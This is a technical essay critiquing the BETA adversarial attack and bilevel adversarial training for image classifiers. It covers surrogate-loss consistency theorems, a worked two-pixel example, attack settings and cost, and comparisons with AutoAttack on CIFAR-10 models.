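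A tighter bound doesn't always lead to a better classifier. Suppose that one classifier has a robust error of 0.25, a bilevel loss of 0.30 and a standard loss of 0.50, and that another has 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45. Minimising the bilevel loss would select the first, while minimising the standard loss would select the second, which is more robust. Lowering either bound doesn't always lower the error either. A ten-class classifier that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 3.32 using base-2 logarithms. Training could lower this to 1.5, and the bound would still allow a robust error of 100%. Robey and colleagues are right that standard training doesn't guarantee a lower robust error, but their own method doesn't guarantee it either.

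### When the attack falls short

Both bounds assume an exact attacker, which nobody has for a deep network. Suppose every image has adversarial examples only in a small region, and the training attack misses that region and stops at a perturbation with a base-2 loss of 0.2. The training objective would then be 0.2, but the robust error would be 100%. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their restart experiment can't rule out isolated maxima with a much larger loss than the ones PGD found.

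This can happen with either objective, since gradient steps on the margin can also miss the maximiser. The ordering of the two bounds is also no longer guaranteed, because an unfinished margin attack may stop where the cross-entropy is higher or lower than at the true maximiser.

A weak training attack can badly mislead the defender. Robey and colleagues trained one network on perturbations from FGSM, a single-step attack. At the end of training, its accuracy on test images was 94.2% under FGSM but 1.5% under ten-step PGD. Both attacks use cross-entropy, so the choice of objective can't explain the difference.

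The bound holds as long as the attacker returns a perturbation with a base-2 loss of at least 1 for every image that has an adversarial example, even if that loss isn't the maximum. Any adversarial example meets this condition, and so does a harmless perturbation with a high enough loss, such as the one in the three-class example.

### Consistency and calibration

An upper bound is informative only when it is small. If the classes overlap, even the best classifier makes many mistakes and has a high loss, so the bound can't distinguish it from a worse one. Statisticians therefore look for a stronger property called consistency. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose average surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value also has an error rate that approaches its lowest possible value.

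Calibration is the corresponding property for a single input. Given the probability of each label at that input, it requires that scores whose expected loss approaches the minimum also give the best prediction. Without an attacker, the two properties are equivalent. Robey and colleagues credit this result to Bartlett and colleagues (2006). With an attacker, the loss on one image depends on the classifier's scores at every point within the budget. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, point out that the problem then no longer splits into separate inputs and that calibration may not be enough for consistency.

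Most of the theory covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier gives each input a single score f(x) and predicts its sign. The quantity α = y·f(x), which is the negative margin with its sign reversed, is positive when the prediction is right. Cross-entropy becomes the convex function φ(α) = log(1 + e^{−α}). Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when its slope at zero is negative, and the slope of cross-entropy there is −1/2.

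With two classes and exact attacks, the standard and bilevel objectives are the same, as shown above, so every two-class theorem about adversarial training with cross-entropy applies to both.

### Convex losses fail under attack

Robey and colleagues report that Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, claimed that no convex surrogate is calibrated under attack for linear classifiers, although some non-convex ones are. They attribute the same claim to Meunier and colleagues, whose abstract concludes more broadly that no convex surrogate can be consistent or calibrated in the adversarial setting, without mentioning linear models. Robey and colleagues also report that Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, disputed the claim about linear classifiers and extended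 the analysis of calibration to other kinds of classifier.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, settled the question of consistency for two classes. They assume that the attacker is exact, that the classifier can be any measurable function, and that φ is continuous, non-negative, never increasing and tends to zero as α grows. Such a loss is consistent under attack if and only if

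$$\inf_\alpha \; \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big) \;<\; \phi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest expected loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely. The condition requires some nonzero score to have a lower expected loss on that input than a score of 0. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of its values at α and −α is never below its value at 0. With cross-entropy, for example, the expected loss is 0.69 at a score of 0 and 0.81 at a score of 1.

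Scores near zero are a problem because an attacker can easily change their sign. The proof of this half of the theorem, which Frank and Niles-Weed adapt from Meunier and colleagues, uses two classes with the same uniform distribution over a ball and an attacker whose budget equals the ball's diameter. Both labels are equally likely at every point, so the lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. A classifier with a score of +0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can move every input labelled −1 to the centre and every input labelled +1 away from it. Its cross-entropy under attack is still only 0.698, against a minimum of 0.693, and approaches the minimum as the two scores shrink towards zero.

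The upper bound still holds here, because 0.698 is 1.007 in base 2, but it is useless. The margin attacker does the same as the cross-entropy attacker, so the bilevel problem fails too. Adding classes that never occur in the data, with very low logits, extends the counterexample to any number of classes. Robey and colleagues write that their formulation "preserves the optimality guarantees engendered by surrogate loss minimization". It preserves the upper bound but loses consistency, which cross-entropy has when there is no attacker. They also criticise the objective of TRADES, a competing training method, for not being calibrated, but their own objective isn't calibrated for two classes either, by the theorem of Meunier and colleagues.

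The theorem does provide a loss that works, the ρ-margin loss. It is 1 when the classifier is wrong, 0 when the classifier is right by at least ρ, and a straight line in between. It meets the condition because at α = ρ the average is 0.5, which is below φ(0) = 1. Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible robust error is at most the corresponding gap in ρ-margin loss under attack. This follows because the ρ-margin loss is never below the classification error, and the two have the same lowest achievable value under attack.

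In this solution, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. For two classes, a zero-sum game with a suitable surrogate therefore has a stronger guarantee than the non-zero-sum game with cross-entropy. However, the ρ-margin loss is hard to train with because it is flat wherever the classifier is wrong, so those images provide no gradient signal. The classification error was unusable for the same reason.

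### Which data distributions cause the failure

The counterexample is extreme, and a loss that fails for some distributions may still work for most. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, determines which distributions cause failure. An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible robust error. It is "unique up to degeneracy" if, for any two such classifiers, every classifier that matches them wherever they agree is also optimal. Frank proves that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker, such as cross-entropy, is consistent under attack exactly when this uniqueness holds.

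For example, suppose the two classes are normally distributed on a line, with equal variances and means at 0 and 2. Uniqueness holds for budgets below 1, half the distance between the means. At a budget of 1, the attacker can shift the two distributions so that they coincide, which makes the inputs uninformative. "Always +1" and "always −1" are then both optimal. A classifier that predicts +1 at a single point and −1 elsewhere is not optimal, because the attacker can exploit that point as in the ball example. If the distributions have the same mean but different variances, uniqueness holds for every budget.

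Frank also cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget, however small, even though the best classifier without an attacker is unique. How to check uniqueness in more than one dimension is still an open problem. However, cross-entropy is consistent when the lowest possible robust error is zero, which is true if the two classes are more than 2ε apart.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, turns these results into rates. When the lowest possible robust error is zero, the robust error is at most the cross-entropy under attack divided by log 2. Dividing by log 2 is the same as switching to base-2 logarithms, so this bound agrees with the chain of bounds above. When the labels are noisy, a linear bound still holds if, under an optimal attack, the probability of a label stays at least a fixed distance from one half.

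One of the paper's examples has two intervals separated by a gap that the attacker can't cross. 75% of the labels are +1 on one interval and 25% on the other. For cross-entropy, the constant in the bound is about 20, so a classifier whose cross-entropy under attack is within 0.001 of the minimum has a robust error within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible. The constant grows without limit as the label probabilities approach one half.

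Another theorem in the same paper bears on the supposed misalignment. Suppose the attacker moves first and alters the data to make the best classifier's cross-entropy as high as possible. Frank proves that the altered data also make the best classifier's error as high as possible, so in this sense attacking the surrogate is the same as attacking the classification error.

These results show that adversarial training with cross-entropy can fail even with a perfect attacker. But the failure comes from how the defender's loss treats scores near zero, and changing the attacker's objective doesn't change that loss. The results therefore don't support the specific complaint of Robey and colleagues.

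### More than two classes

The attacker's misalignment appears only with three or more classes, so the two-class theorems can't show whether the margin helps in that case. Frank lists consistency under attack with more than two classes as an open problem. For future work, Robey and colleagues suggest analysing BETA in light of Frank and Niles-Weed's results.

The chain of bounds shows that both formulations are consistent for any number of classes if images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. Some function then labels every allowed perturbation correctly, and scaling up its logits brings its cross-entropy under attack towards zero. Both the standard and the bilevel objective therefore have an infimum of zero, and any sequence of classifiers that approaches it has a robust error that also approaches zero. This separation condition is close to the usual assumption about adversarial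 examples, that a perturbation within the budget never changes what the image shows.

The argument lets the classifier be any function, but a real network can represent only some functions. H-consistency accounts for this by comparing a classifier only with others in the same family H of functions. Frank and Niles-Weed report that Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved H-consistency under attack for a variant of the ρ-margin loss and typical families of functions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) presents H-consistency bounds for "smooth adversarial comp-sum losses" in multiclass classification. Comp-sum losses include cross-entropy, and the adversarial versions lead to training algorithms that minimise them with a regularisation term. These guarantees are for specially designed losses and don't carry over to cross-entropy evaluated at a PGD or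 BETA perturbation.

### A reflected loss for the attacker

Mianjy and Arora (2024), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, also give the attacker and defender different objectives. Robey and colleagues describe this method as equivalent to a bilevel problem in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy. They report that the paper focuses on two-class problems, shows improved robustness and provides convergence guarantees.

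Reflecting the two-class cross-entropy through the origin changes the sign of both the loss and its argument:

$$\phi(\alpha) = \log(1+e^{-\alpha}) \quad\longrightarrow\quad -\phi(-\alpha) = -\log(1+e^{\alpha})$$

Robey and colleagues say an attacker should maximise a lower bound on the classification error. The reflected loss is such a bound because it is never above zero. But the reflected loss, the original surrogate loss and the negative margin all rise whenever α falls, so an attacker that solves the maximisation exactly would choose the same perturbations with any of the three.

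When the classifier is right by a margin of α = 10, the slope of cross-entropy is about 0.00005 in magnitude, while that of the reflected loss is almost 1. The reflected loss therefore avoids the vanishing gradients that hamper attacks using cross-entropy. The negative margin also avoids them, because its slope with respect to α is always −1.

Proposition 1 also doesn't guarantee convergence. With two classes, cross-entropy is already aligned, so the improvement in robustness that Mianjy and Arora found in that case can't come from correcting a misaligned objective. It more likely comes from easier optimisation, which the negative margin could also give the attacker.

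## How to run the BETA attack

BETA (Algorithm 1 in Robey and colleagues' paper) uses gradients to search for the perturbation that maximises the negative margin. The attacker needs the network's weights, an image x with its label y, a budget ε and a number of steps T.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

1. For each wrong class j, draw a random starting perturbation η_j. With colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each value of the altered image is uniform between max(x − ε, 0) and min(x + ε, 1).
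2. Compute the gradient of the negative margin for class j at x + η_j, and let an optimiser take one step that raises this margin.
3. Project the result by moving any value outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection T times for every wrong class.
5. Compute the negative margin that each search has reached for its own class, and return the perturbation with the largest:

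$$j^\star = \arg\max_{j \neq y} M_\theta(x+\eta_j, y)_j, \qquad \eta^\star = \eta_{j^\star}$$

The printed pseudocode uses inconsistent notation. It draws η_j from a range around the image x and projects it onto a set of images, but then adds x again before computing the margin. Storing either the altered image or the perturbation, and using the same one throughout, fixes this. The printed loops also include the correct class, but that search can be skipped because the class's margin against itself is always zero. Most software libraries supply optimisers that minimise, so the attacker has to give them the margin with its sign reversed.

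The attack can miss adversarial examples in two other ways. Algorithm 1 keeps only the last perturbation of each search, so it misses an adversarial example that the search reaches at step 12 but leaves by step 30. It also scores each search only by the class it targeted. Suppose the first class is correct and the search for class 3 ends with logits (1.0, 1.2, 0.9). The classifier wrongly predicts class 2, but the search scores only −0.1, so the attack may instead choose a harmless perturbation that scores −0.05. Checking the prediction at every step solves both problems and adds almost no computation, since each gradient computation already produces the logits.

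### Two steps on one image

Take an "image" of two pixels with values (0.50, 0.03) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10. The first pixel can then range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0 to 0.13. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels, and let the three logits be

$$\big(2,\;\; 1.5 + 3u - v,\;\; 1.2 - 6u + 4v\big)$$

The correct label is class 1, which the classifier predicts for the unaltered image. The negative margins are −0.5 + 3u − v for class 2 and −0.8 − 6u + 4v for class 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, each step moves both pixels by 0.06 along the sign of the gradient.

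| Search | | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | Pixels | (0.52, 0.04) | (0.58, 0.00) | (0.60, 0.00) |
| | Margin | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Class 3 | Pixels | (0.53, 0.05) | (0.47, 0.11) | (0.41, 0.13) |
| | Margin | −0.90 | −0.30 | 0.14 |

In the search for class 2, the first step would take the second pixel to −0.02, so the projection sets it back to 0. The second step would take the first pixel to 0.64, which is beyond the budget, so the projection sets it back to 0.60. This search can't improve further, and the classifier still predicts the correct class. The search for class 3 starts at a lower margin but ends at 0.14, with logits (2, 1.13, 2.14). BETA returns the perturbation from this search, which produces an adversarial example.

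An ordinary margin attack runs a single search and at each step raises the margin of whichever wrong class has the largest margin. From the starting point (0.53, 0.05), that is class 2, so the attack raises class 2's margin towards −0.17 and fails. It succeeds only if class 3 has the largest margin at the start, as it does at about 43% of the allowed starting points. With two random starts, which take as much computation as BETA's two searches, its chance of success is 68%.

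Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) used examples like this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* to motivate searching for each class separately. They drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a single number as input. When an adversarial example existed, separate searches always found one. An ordinary attack with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% of the time when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable.

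For a linear classifier, each wrong class's margin is a linear function of the image, so a gradient search on one margin can't get stuck before reaching its maximum. The largest of these margins is not linear and can have a separate peak for each class, so a search on it can stop at a lower peak. Gowal and colleagues use this to prove that one search per wrong class finds the largest margin whenever the classifier is linear over all the perturbations the budget allows.

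### Choosing the settings

Robey and colleagues use a step size of 2/255 for all their attacks. When they compare BETA with AutoAttack, they run BETA for 30 steps from one random start per class, using the RMSprop optimiser. They suggest Adam as an alternative.

PGD's steps depend only on the sign of the gradient, not its size. RMSprop divides each value's gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients, so a value moves less when its gradient is smaller than it has recently been. Adam does the same and also averages the gradients, so a value whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less. Multiplying all the logits by a constant has practically no effect on any of these steps, so BETA avoids much of the sensitivity to scale that Croce and Hein criticise in the margin loss.

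In Gowal and colleagues' experience, Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size. Sign steps were sometimes more efficient, for example on networks whose activation functions saturate. They usually start with the margin loss, Adam and a step size of 0.1, which they divide by 10 halfway through the attack and again three quarters of the way through. The popular combination of cross-entropy, sign steps and a fixed step size of about ε/10 was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year.

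Some evidence supports a step of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Croce and Hein compared fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum (a term that carries over part of the previous step). For each of the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, ε/4 with momentum was most often the strongest. But their attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), did better by adjusting the step as it ran. With the margin loss, it lowered average robust accuracy across 43 models from 50.42% to 49.46%.

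APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed iterations. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the objective. It also halves it if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best value hasn't improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Shrinking the steps this way lets APGD explore the allowed region early and refine the result later.

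RMSprop may unintentionally give BETA a similar schedule. In PyTorch's default version, the running average of squared gradients starts at zero, and each new value has a weight of 0.01. The first step is therefore ten times the nominal size, or 20/255, which moves every colour value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range. If the gradient stayed constant, the step would shrink to about 6.5/255 by step 10 and 3.9/255 by step 30. RMSprop is itself an adaptive method, although Robey and colleagues call BETA "heuristic-free" and contrast it with attacks that need adaptive learning rates.

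The right number of steps depends on the step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD with a fixed step size for 1,000 iterations, and its loss levelled off early at values below those that APGD reached. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. To check whether 30 steps are enough, one can double T and see whether the model misclassifies more images. If it doesn't, the attack has levelled off, though possibly below the maximum.

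A restart repeats the whole attack from a new random point. Gowal and colleagues advise tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single start, then adding as many restarts as computing time allows. BETA already uses nine random starts on CIFAR-10, but only one per wrong class. On the CIFAR-10 models that Gowal and colleagues tested, a single start per class was stronger than hundreds of restarts of an ordinary attack.

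### The cost, and which classes to target

Each step of each search needs its own gradient computation. The searches can't share gradients because they are at different points after the random start. On CIFAR-10, 30 steps for each of the 9 wrong classes take 270 gradients per image, compared with 20 for 20-step PGD. The 10,000 test images therefore need 2.7 million. The count is proportional to the number of wrong classes, K − 1, so an image needs 2,970 gradients on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 29,970 on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

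A graphics processor can run the nine searches at once as a batch of nine images, which takes less time but the same amount of computation. An evaluator who only wants to count mistakes can reduce the computation by skipping images that the classifier already gets wrong and stopping work on each remaining image as soon as any search succeeds. If a classifier has 85% accuracy on unaltered images and 50% under attack, only half of the images need all 270 gradients.

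When there are many classes, targeting only the likeliest ones saves computation. Croce and Hein's targeted attack uses the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on K. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 27.7% under the targeted attack and 32.0% under the untargeted one, although the targeted attack tried only 9 of the 999 wrong classes. These comparisons somewhat favour the targeted version, which ran nine searches while the untargeted one ran five. Gowal and colleagues matched the computation and still found that targeting the top two classes beat an ordinary attack on all three of their ImageNet models and three of their four CIFAR-10 models.

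An attack that skips some wrong classes can miss adversarial examples, even if its search of the others is exact. In the two-pixel example, class 2 has a higher logit than class 3 on the unaltered image, so an attack limited to the most likely wrong class would never search for class 3 and would miss the adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, it makes sense to search all nine wrong classes. On ImageNet, an evaluator can start with about nine and add more until the number of mistakes stops rising.

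### How much of BETA is new

Attacks based on differences between logits are much older than BETA. Carlini and Wagner had already used one in 2016. For a chosen class t, the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the attack's objective as

$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t\Big)$$

where x′ is the altered image and z its logits. Once class t has the highest logit, the second term is zero and the attack only reduces the size of the change. Later researchers took the margin out of this formula and maximised it within a fixed budget, usually against the correct class rather than for a chosen one. They still call it the CW loss.

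MultiTargeted (Gowal et al., 2019) picks a new wrong class t at each restart and maximises z_t − z_y, the same negative margin that BETA maximises. The targeted version of APGD (Croce and Hein, 2020) maximises a targeted form of DLR, which has the same difference in its numerator.

| Attack | Objective | Target classes | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | size of the change plus c times a margin, minimised | one chosen class | Adam |
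| PGD on the CW loss | $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$ | whichever wrong class is ahead | usually sign steps |
| MultiTargeted | $z_t - z_y$ | each wrong class, or the likeliest | Adam, step cut from 0.1 to 0.001 |
| Targeted APGD | $\dfrac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$ | the nine likeliest | sign steps with momentum, halved when progress stalls |
| BETA | $z_j - z_y$ | every wrong class | RMSprop or Adam |

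In the formula for targeted APGD, π₁ is the class with the highest logit, π₃ the third highest and π₄ the fourth, so the attack needs at least four classes.

BETA and MultiTargeted both run one gradient search per wrong class on the same objective, so as an attack, BETA is MultiTargeted with different settings. BETA returns the perturbation with the largest margin, whereas MultiTargeted keeps any that fools the classifier, but this difference matters little when counting mistakes. BETA also uses far less computation. In their largest CIFAR-10 tests, Gowal and colleagues ran MultiTargeted for 1,000 steps from 20 starts for each of nine classes, or 180,000 gradients per image.

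Robey and colleagues acknowledge the earlier attack by Gowal and colleagues and state two differences. The earlier theory covers only linear functions, while Proposition 1 holds for any classifier. Gowal and colleagues also didn't use their attack for training, whereas BETA-AT trains with BETA.

The theoretical difference is smaller than it sounds. Gowal and colleagues prove that a gradient search finds the largest margin if the classifier is linear within the perturbation budget, and they note that the argument extends to strictly monotonic logit differences. Proposition 1 instead assumes an exact maximiser, so it doesn't extend this guarantee to deep networks. Robey and colleagues leave a convergence analysis of BETA for future work, so the training method is a clearer advance than the theory.

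### When the attack fails

If BETA's searches stop before reaching their maxima, it can choose the wrong class. After one step in the two-pixel example, the margins are −0.23 for class 2 and −0.30 for class 3, so BETA would return the perturbation for class 2, although an adversarial example exists only for class 3. Negative margins would prove that an image is safe only if the attacker knew how far each search could be from its maximum. For example, if every search were certain to end within 0.1 of its maximum, a best margin of −0.2 would prove that no adversarial example exists. No such bound is available for a deep network, so Proposition 1 does not guarantee that an image is safe when the attack fails.

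BETA's search fell short in one of Robey and colleagues' own experiments. They attacked the final checkpoint of a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. The network's accuracy was 40.21% under ten-step BETA, 39.90% under ten-step PGD and 39.45% under forty-step PGD. An exact margin attack would fool the classifier on every image that any other attack can, so BETA must have missed adversarial examples for at least 76 of the 10,000 test images. Even ten-step PGD, which computes a ninth as many gradients, found some that BETA didn't. The accuracies alone don't show whether BETA needed more steps, got stuck or discarded successes through its scoring rule.

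Running too few steps is the easiest of these faults to detect, because the margins are still rising when the attack ends. Local maxima, where every small step lowers the margin although a higher value exists elsewhere, are harder to detect. When searches get stuck at them, those for the same class usually end at different margins from different starting points, and each new restart fools the classifier on a few more images.

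Searching separately for each class is less useful on networks with many local maxima. On a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST, an ordinary attack with 1,800 restarts reduced accuracy to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted with 200 restarts for each of nine classes reduced it to 88.43%. On their CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 44.05% with 20 restarts per class, compared with 44.51% for the ordinary attack with 180 restarts. Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to how close to linear each network is around its test images. They compared the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points near an image and found that the CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly, while the MNIST network did not. For networks that are less linear, they recommend using the computing time for more restarts with a single loss.

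Masked gradients are a more serious problem. Some defences make a network's gradients vanish or point in useless directions without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein tested a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the classifier's output discontinuous. The classifier's accuracy was 79.28% on unaltered images and 32.34% under targeted APGD. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when given more queries and restarts. BETA depends on the same kind of gradients as targeted APGD, so it would probably overestimate this network's robustness too.

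If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, that is a clear warning that the gradient attack is failing. Another warning is that very large steps work better than moderate ones. Croce and Hein observed this on several defences, and they suggest that PGD with such steps is closer to an informed random search than to an ascent. An evaluator can also raise the perturbation budget to 0.5, which lets the attacker turn every image the same grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%. If its measured accuracy under BETA is well above 10%, the attack is failing.

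Changing the objective can also expose missed adversarial examples. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss is the most reliable single loss on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy. Using both within one PGD run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points on average. Switching losses changes the search direction, which can move the search away from a point where the margin has stopped rising.

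## How to judge a robustness estimate

Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so if two attacks give different figures for the same classifier and images, the lower figure is the better estimate. Robey and colleagues support BETA with a comparison against AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack gave a slightly lower figure, and so a better estimate, on every model in that comparison.

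Several attacks together can give a better estimate than any one of them, because each may fool the network on different images. Croce and Hein ran four attacks separately on a CIFAR-10 network with 92.80% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy was 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% under the individual attacks, but it classified just 29.35% of the images correctly under all four. An evaluator should therefore record which images the network misclassifies under each attack, and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

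An upper bound doesn't show how far it is above the true robust accuracy. For some classifiers, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. In Croce and Hein's tests, one network for handwritten digits had a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so that estimate was at most 0.64 percentage points too high. Robey and colleagues report no lower bounds for their CIFAR-10 models, so all the estimates for a model could be too high by an unknown amount.

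The precision of a robustness estimate also depends on the number of test images. For a robust accuracy of about 67%, the standard error is 1.5 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 points with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A difference of a tenth of a point between two attacks is meaningful only if both are tested on the same images.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

The standard version of AutoAttack runs these attacks in order:

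1. **APGD on cross-entropy.** It makes one run of 100 steps and accepts any wrong class.
2. **Targeted APGD.** It maximises the targeted DLR loss for 100 steps on each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
3. **Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary).** It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, instead of searching within a fixed budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It also takes 100 steps for each of nine classes, and succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits within the budget.
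4. **Square Attack.** It changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients, and may run the classifier 5,000 times per image.

Each attack receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir counted the forward and backward passes through the network for an image that withstands all four attacks. The attacks take 200, 1,800, 2,727 and 5,000 passes, or 9,727 in total.

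Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which the researchers had reached with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

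Robey and colleagues describe AutoAttack as using "100 iterations and 5 restarts" and say that the restarts give it an unfair computational advantage. But they also say that they ran the default implementation, which has no such restarts. *AutoAttack*, Croce and Hein's (2020) documentation for their software, lists a single run of APGD on cross-entropy and one run per target class for the two targeted attacks. The five restarts belong to AutoAttack+, a version that requires more computation. The mistake is understandable because the introduction to Croce and Hein's paper still mentions five restarts, while a later section describes the version without them. The 100 iterations are correct for the three gradient attacks but not for Square Attack. AutoAttack does have a large computational advantage over BETA, but it comes from the extra steps and attacks rather than from restarts.

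### BETA and AutoAttack on nine models

Robey and colleagues compared the attacks on nine CIFAR-10 models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. They gave targeted APGD the same 30 steps and single start per class as BETA. The table shows robust accuracy under each attack, in percent. WRN stands for wide residual network, a type of image classifier, and the numbers after it give its depth and width.

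| Model | BETA | Targeted APGD | AutoAttack | BETA minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. WRN-70-16 | 70.78 | 70.75 | 70.69 | 0.09 |
| 2. WRN-28-10 | 67.37 | 67.33 | 67.31 | 0.06 |
| 3. WRN-70-16 | 66.75 | 66.71 | 66.58 | 0.17 |
| 4. WRN-70-16 | 66.27 | 66.26 | 66.11 | 0.16 |
| 5. WRN-A4 | 65.88 | 65.88 | 65.79 | 0.09 |
| 6. WRN-106-16 | 64.73 | 64.71 | 64.64 | 0.09 |
| 7. WRN-70-16 | 64.36 | 64.27 | 64.25 | 0.11 |
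| 8. WRN-28-10 | 63.58 | 63.45 | 63.44 | 0.14 |
| 9. WRN-70-16 | 63.38 | 63.37 | 63.35 | 0.03 |

BETA's estimate is higher than AutoAttack's on all nine models, by an average of 0.10 points. The gap ranges from 3 to 17 images out of 10,000, and the models rank in the same order under both attacks. This gap is too small to matter for most purposes, and Robey and colleagues are right to call the results almost identical.

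The differences between the AutoAttack and BETA estimates are net differences. If AutoAttack's estimate is 10 images lower, AutoAttack may have fooled the model on every image that BETA did, plus 10 more. Or it may have succeeded on 25 images where BETA failed, and failed on 15 where BETA succeeded. In the second case, running both attacks would give a better estimate than AutoAttack alone. Robey and colleagues don't report which images each attack succeeded on.

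The fairest comparison in the table is between BETA and targeted APGD, because both compute 270 gradients per image. BETA's estimate is higher on eight models and equal on one, with an average difference of 0.04 points, or four images. Robey and colleagues present BETA's use of an off-the-shelf optimiser as an advantage over APGD's special step-size rules. The table shows that the simpler optimiser performs almost as well, but it doesn't show any gain.

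The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that the method "matches and in some cases outperforms state-of-the-art attacks". This comparison does not support the second half of that claim, but another experiment in the paper gives it some support. Robey and colleagues attacked the best and last checkpoints of four networks trained with other methods, and ten-step BETA gave a lower accuracy than APGD on six of the eight checkpoints.

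However, APGD performed suspiciously badly in that experiment. On the last checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, accuracy was 42.62% under APGD but 39.90% under ordinary ten-step PGD, although Croce and Hein found APGD stronger than PGD on most of the models they tested. Robey and colleagues don't give the loss or number of steps they used for APGD here, and implementations vary considerably. Torchattacks, another software library, runs targeted APGD for 10 steps by default, while AutoAttack runs it for 100. A name such as "APGD" therefore doesn't identify an attack unless the evaluator also gives the implementation and its settings.

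### What the speed-up measures

Robey and colleagues also found BETA 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average. They write that AutoAttack's additional time "does not yield a better estimate of the robustness of these models", but in their own table AutoAttack's estimate is lower, and therefore better, on every model. Elsewhere they call BETA "roughly five times as effective as AutoAttack", but the factor of five refers to running time, not to the number of images fooled.

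Most of AutoAttack's time on such models goes to attacks that contribute nothing. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?* (2025), switched its parts on and off on four models, three of them from RobustBench, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One was a WRN-28-10 that appears to be model 2 in the table above. With random starts switched off, they obtained these results under the 8/255 budget:

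| Attacks run | Share of images fooled | Passes per image | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 74 |
| plus targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 |
| plus targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 |
| plus Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 |

Targeted FAB and Square Attack took 77% of AutoAttack's running time and fooled no additional images. Leaving them out would make AutoAttack 4.4 times faster with the same result. An evaluator could therefore get most of BETA's speed-up on this model without changing the attacker's objective or optimiser. Cutting targeted APGD from 100 steps to 30 would save more time.

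These measurements also suggest that BETA could be faster than Robey and colleagues found. Its 270 gradients take about 540 passes per image, one forwards and one backwards for each gradient. AutoAttack averaged 6,683 passes, 12 times as many. Melis and colleagues found that a pass took about the same time in all four parts of AutoAttack, so AutoAttack should take roughly 12 times as long as BETA. The speedup that Robey and colleagues measured, 5.11, may be smaller because of BETA's implementation, or because of differences in hardware or in the models.

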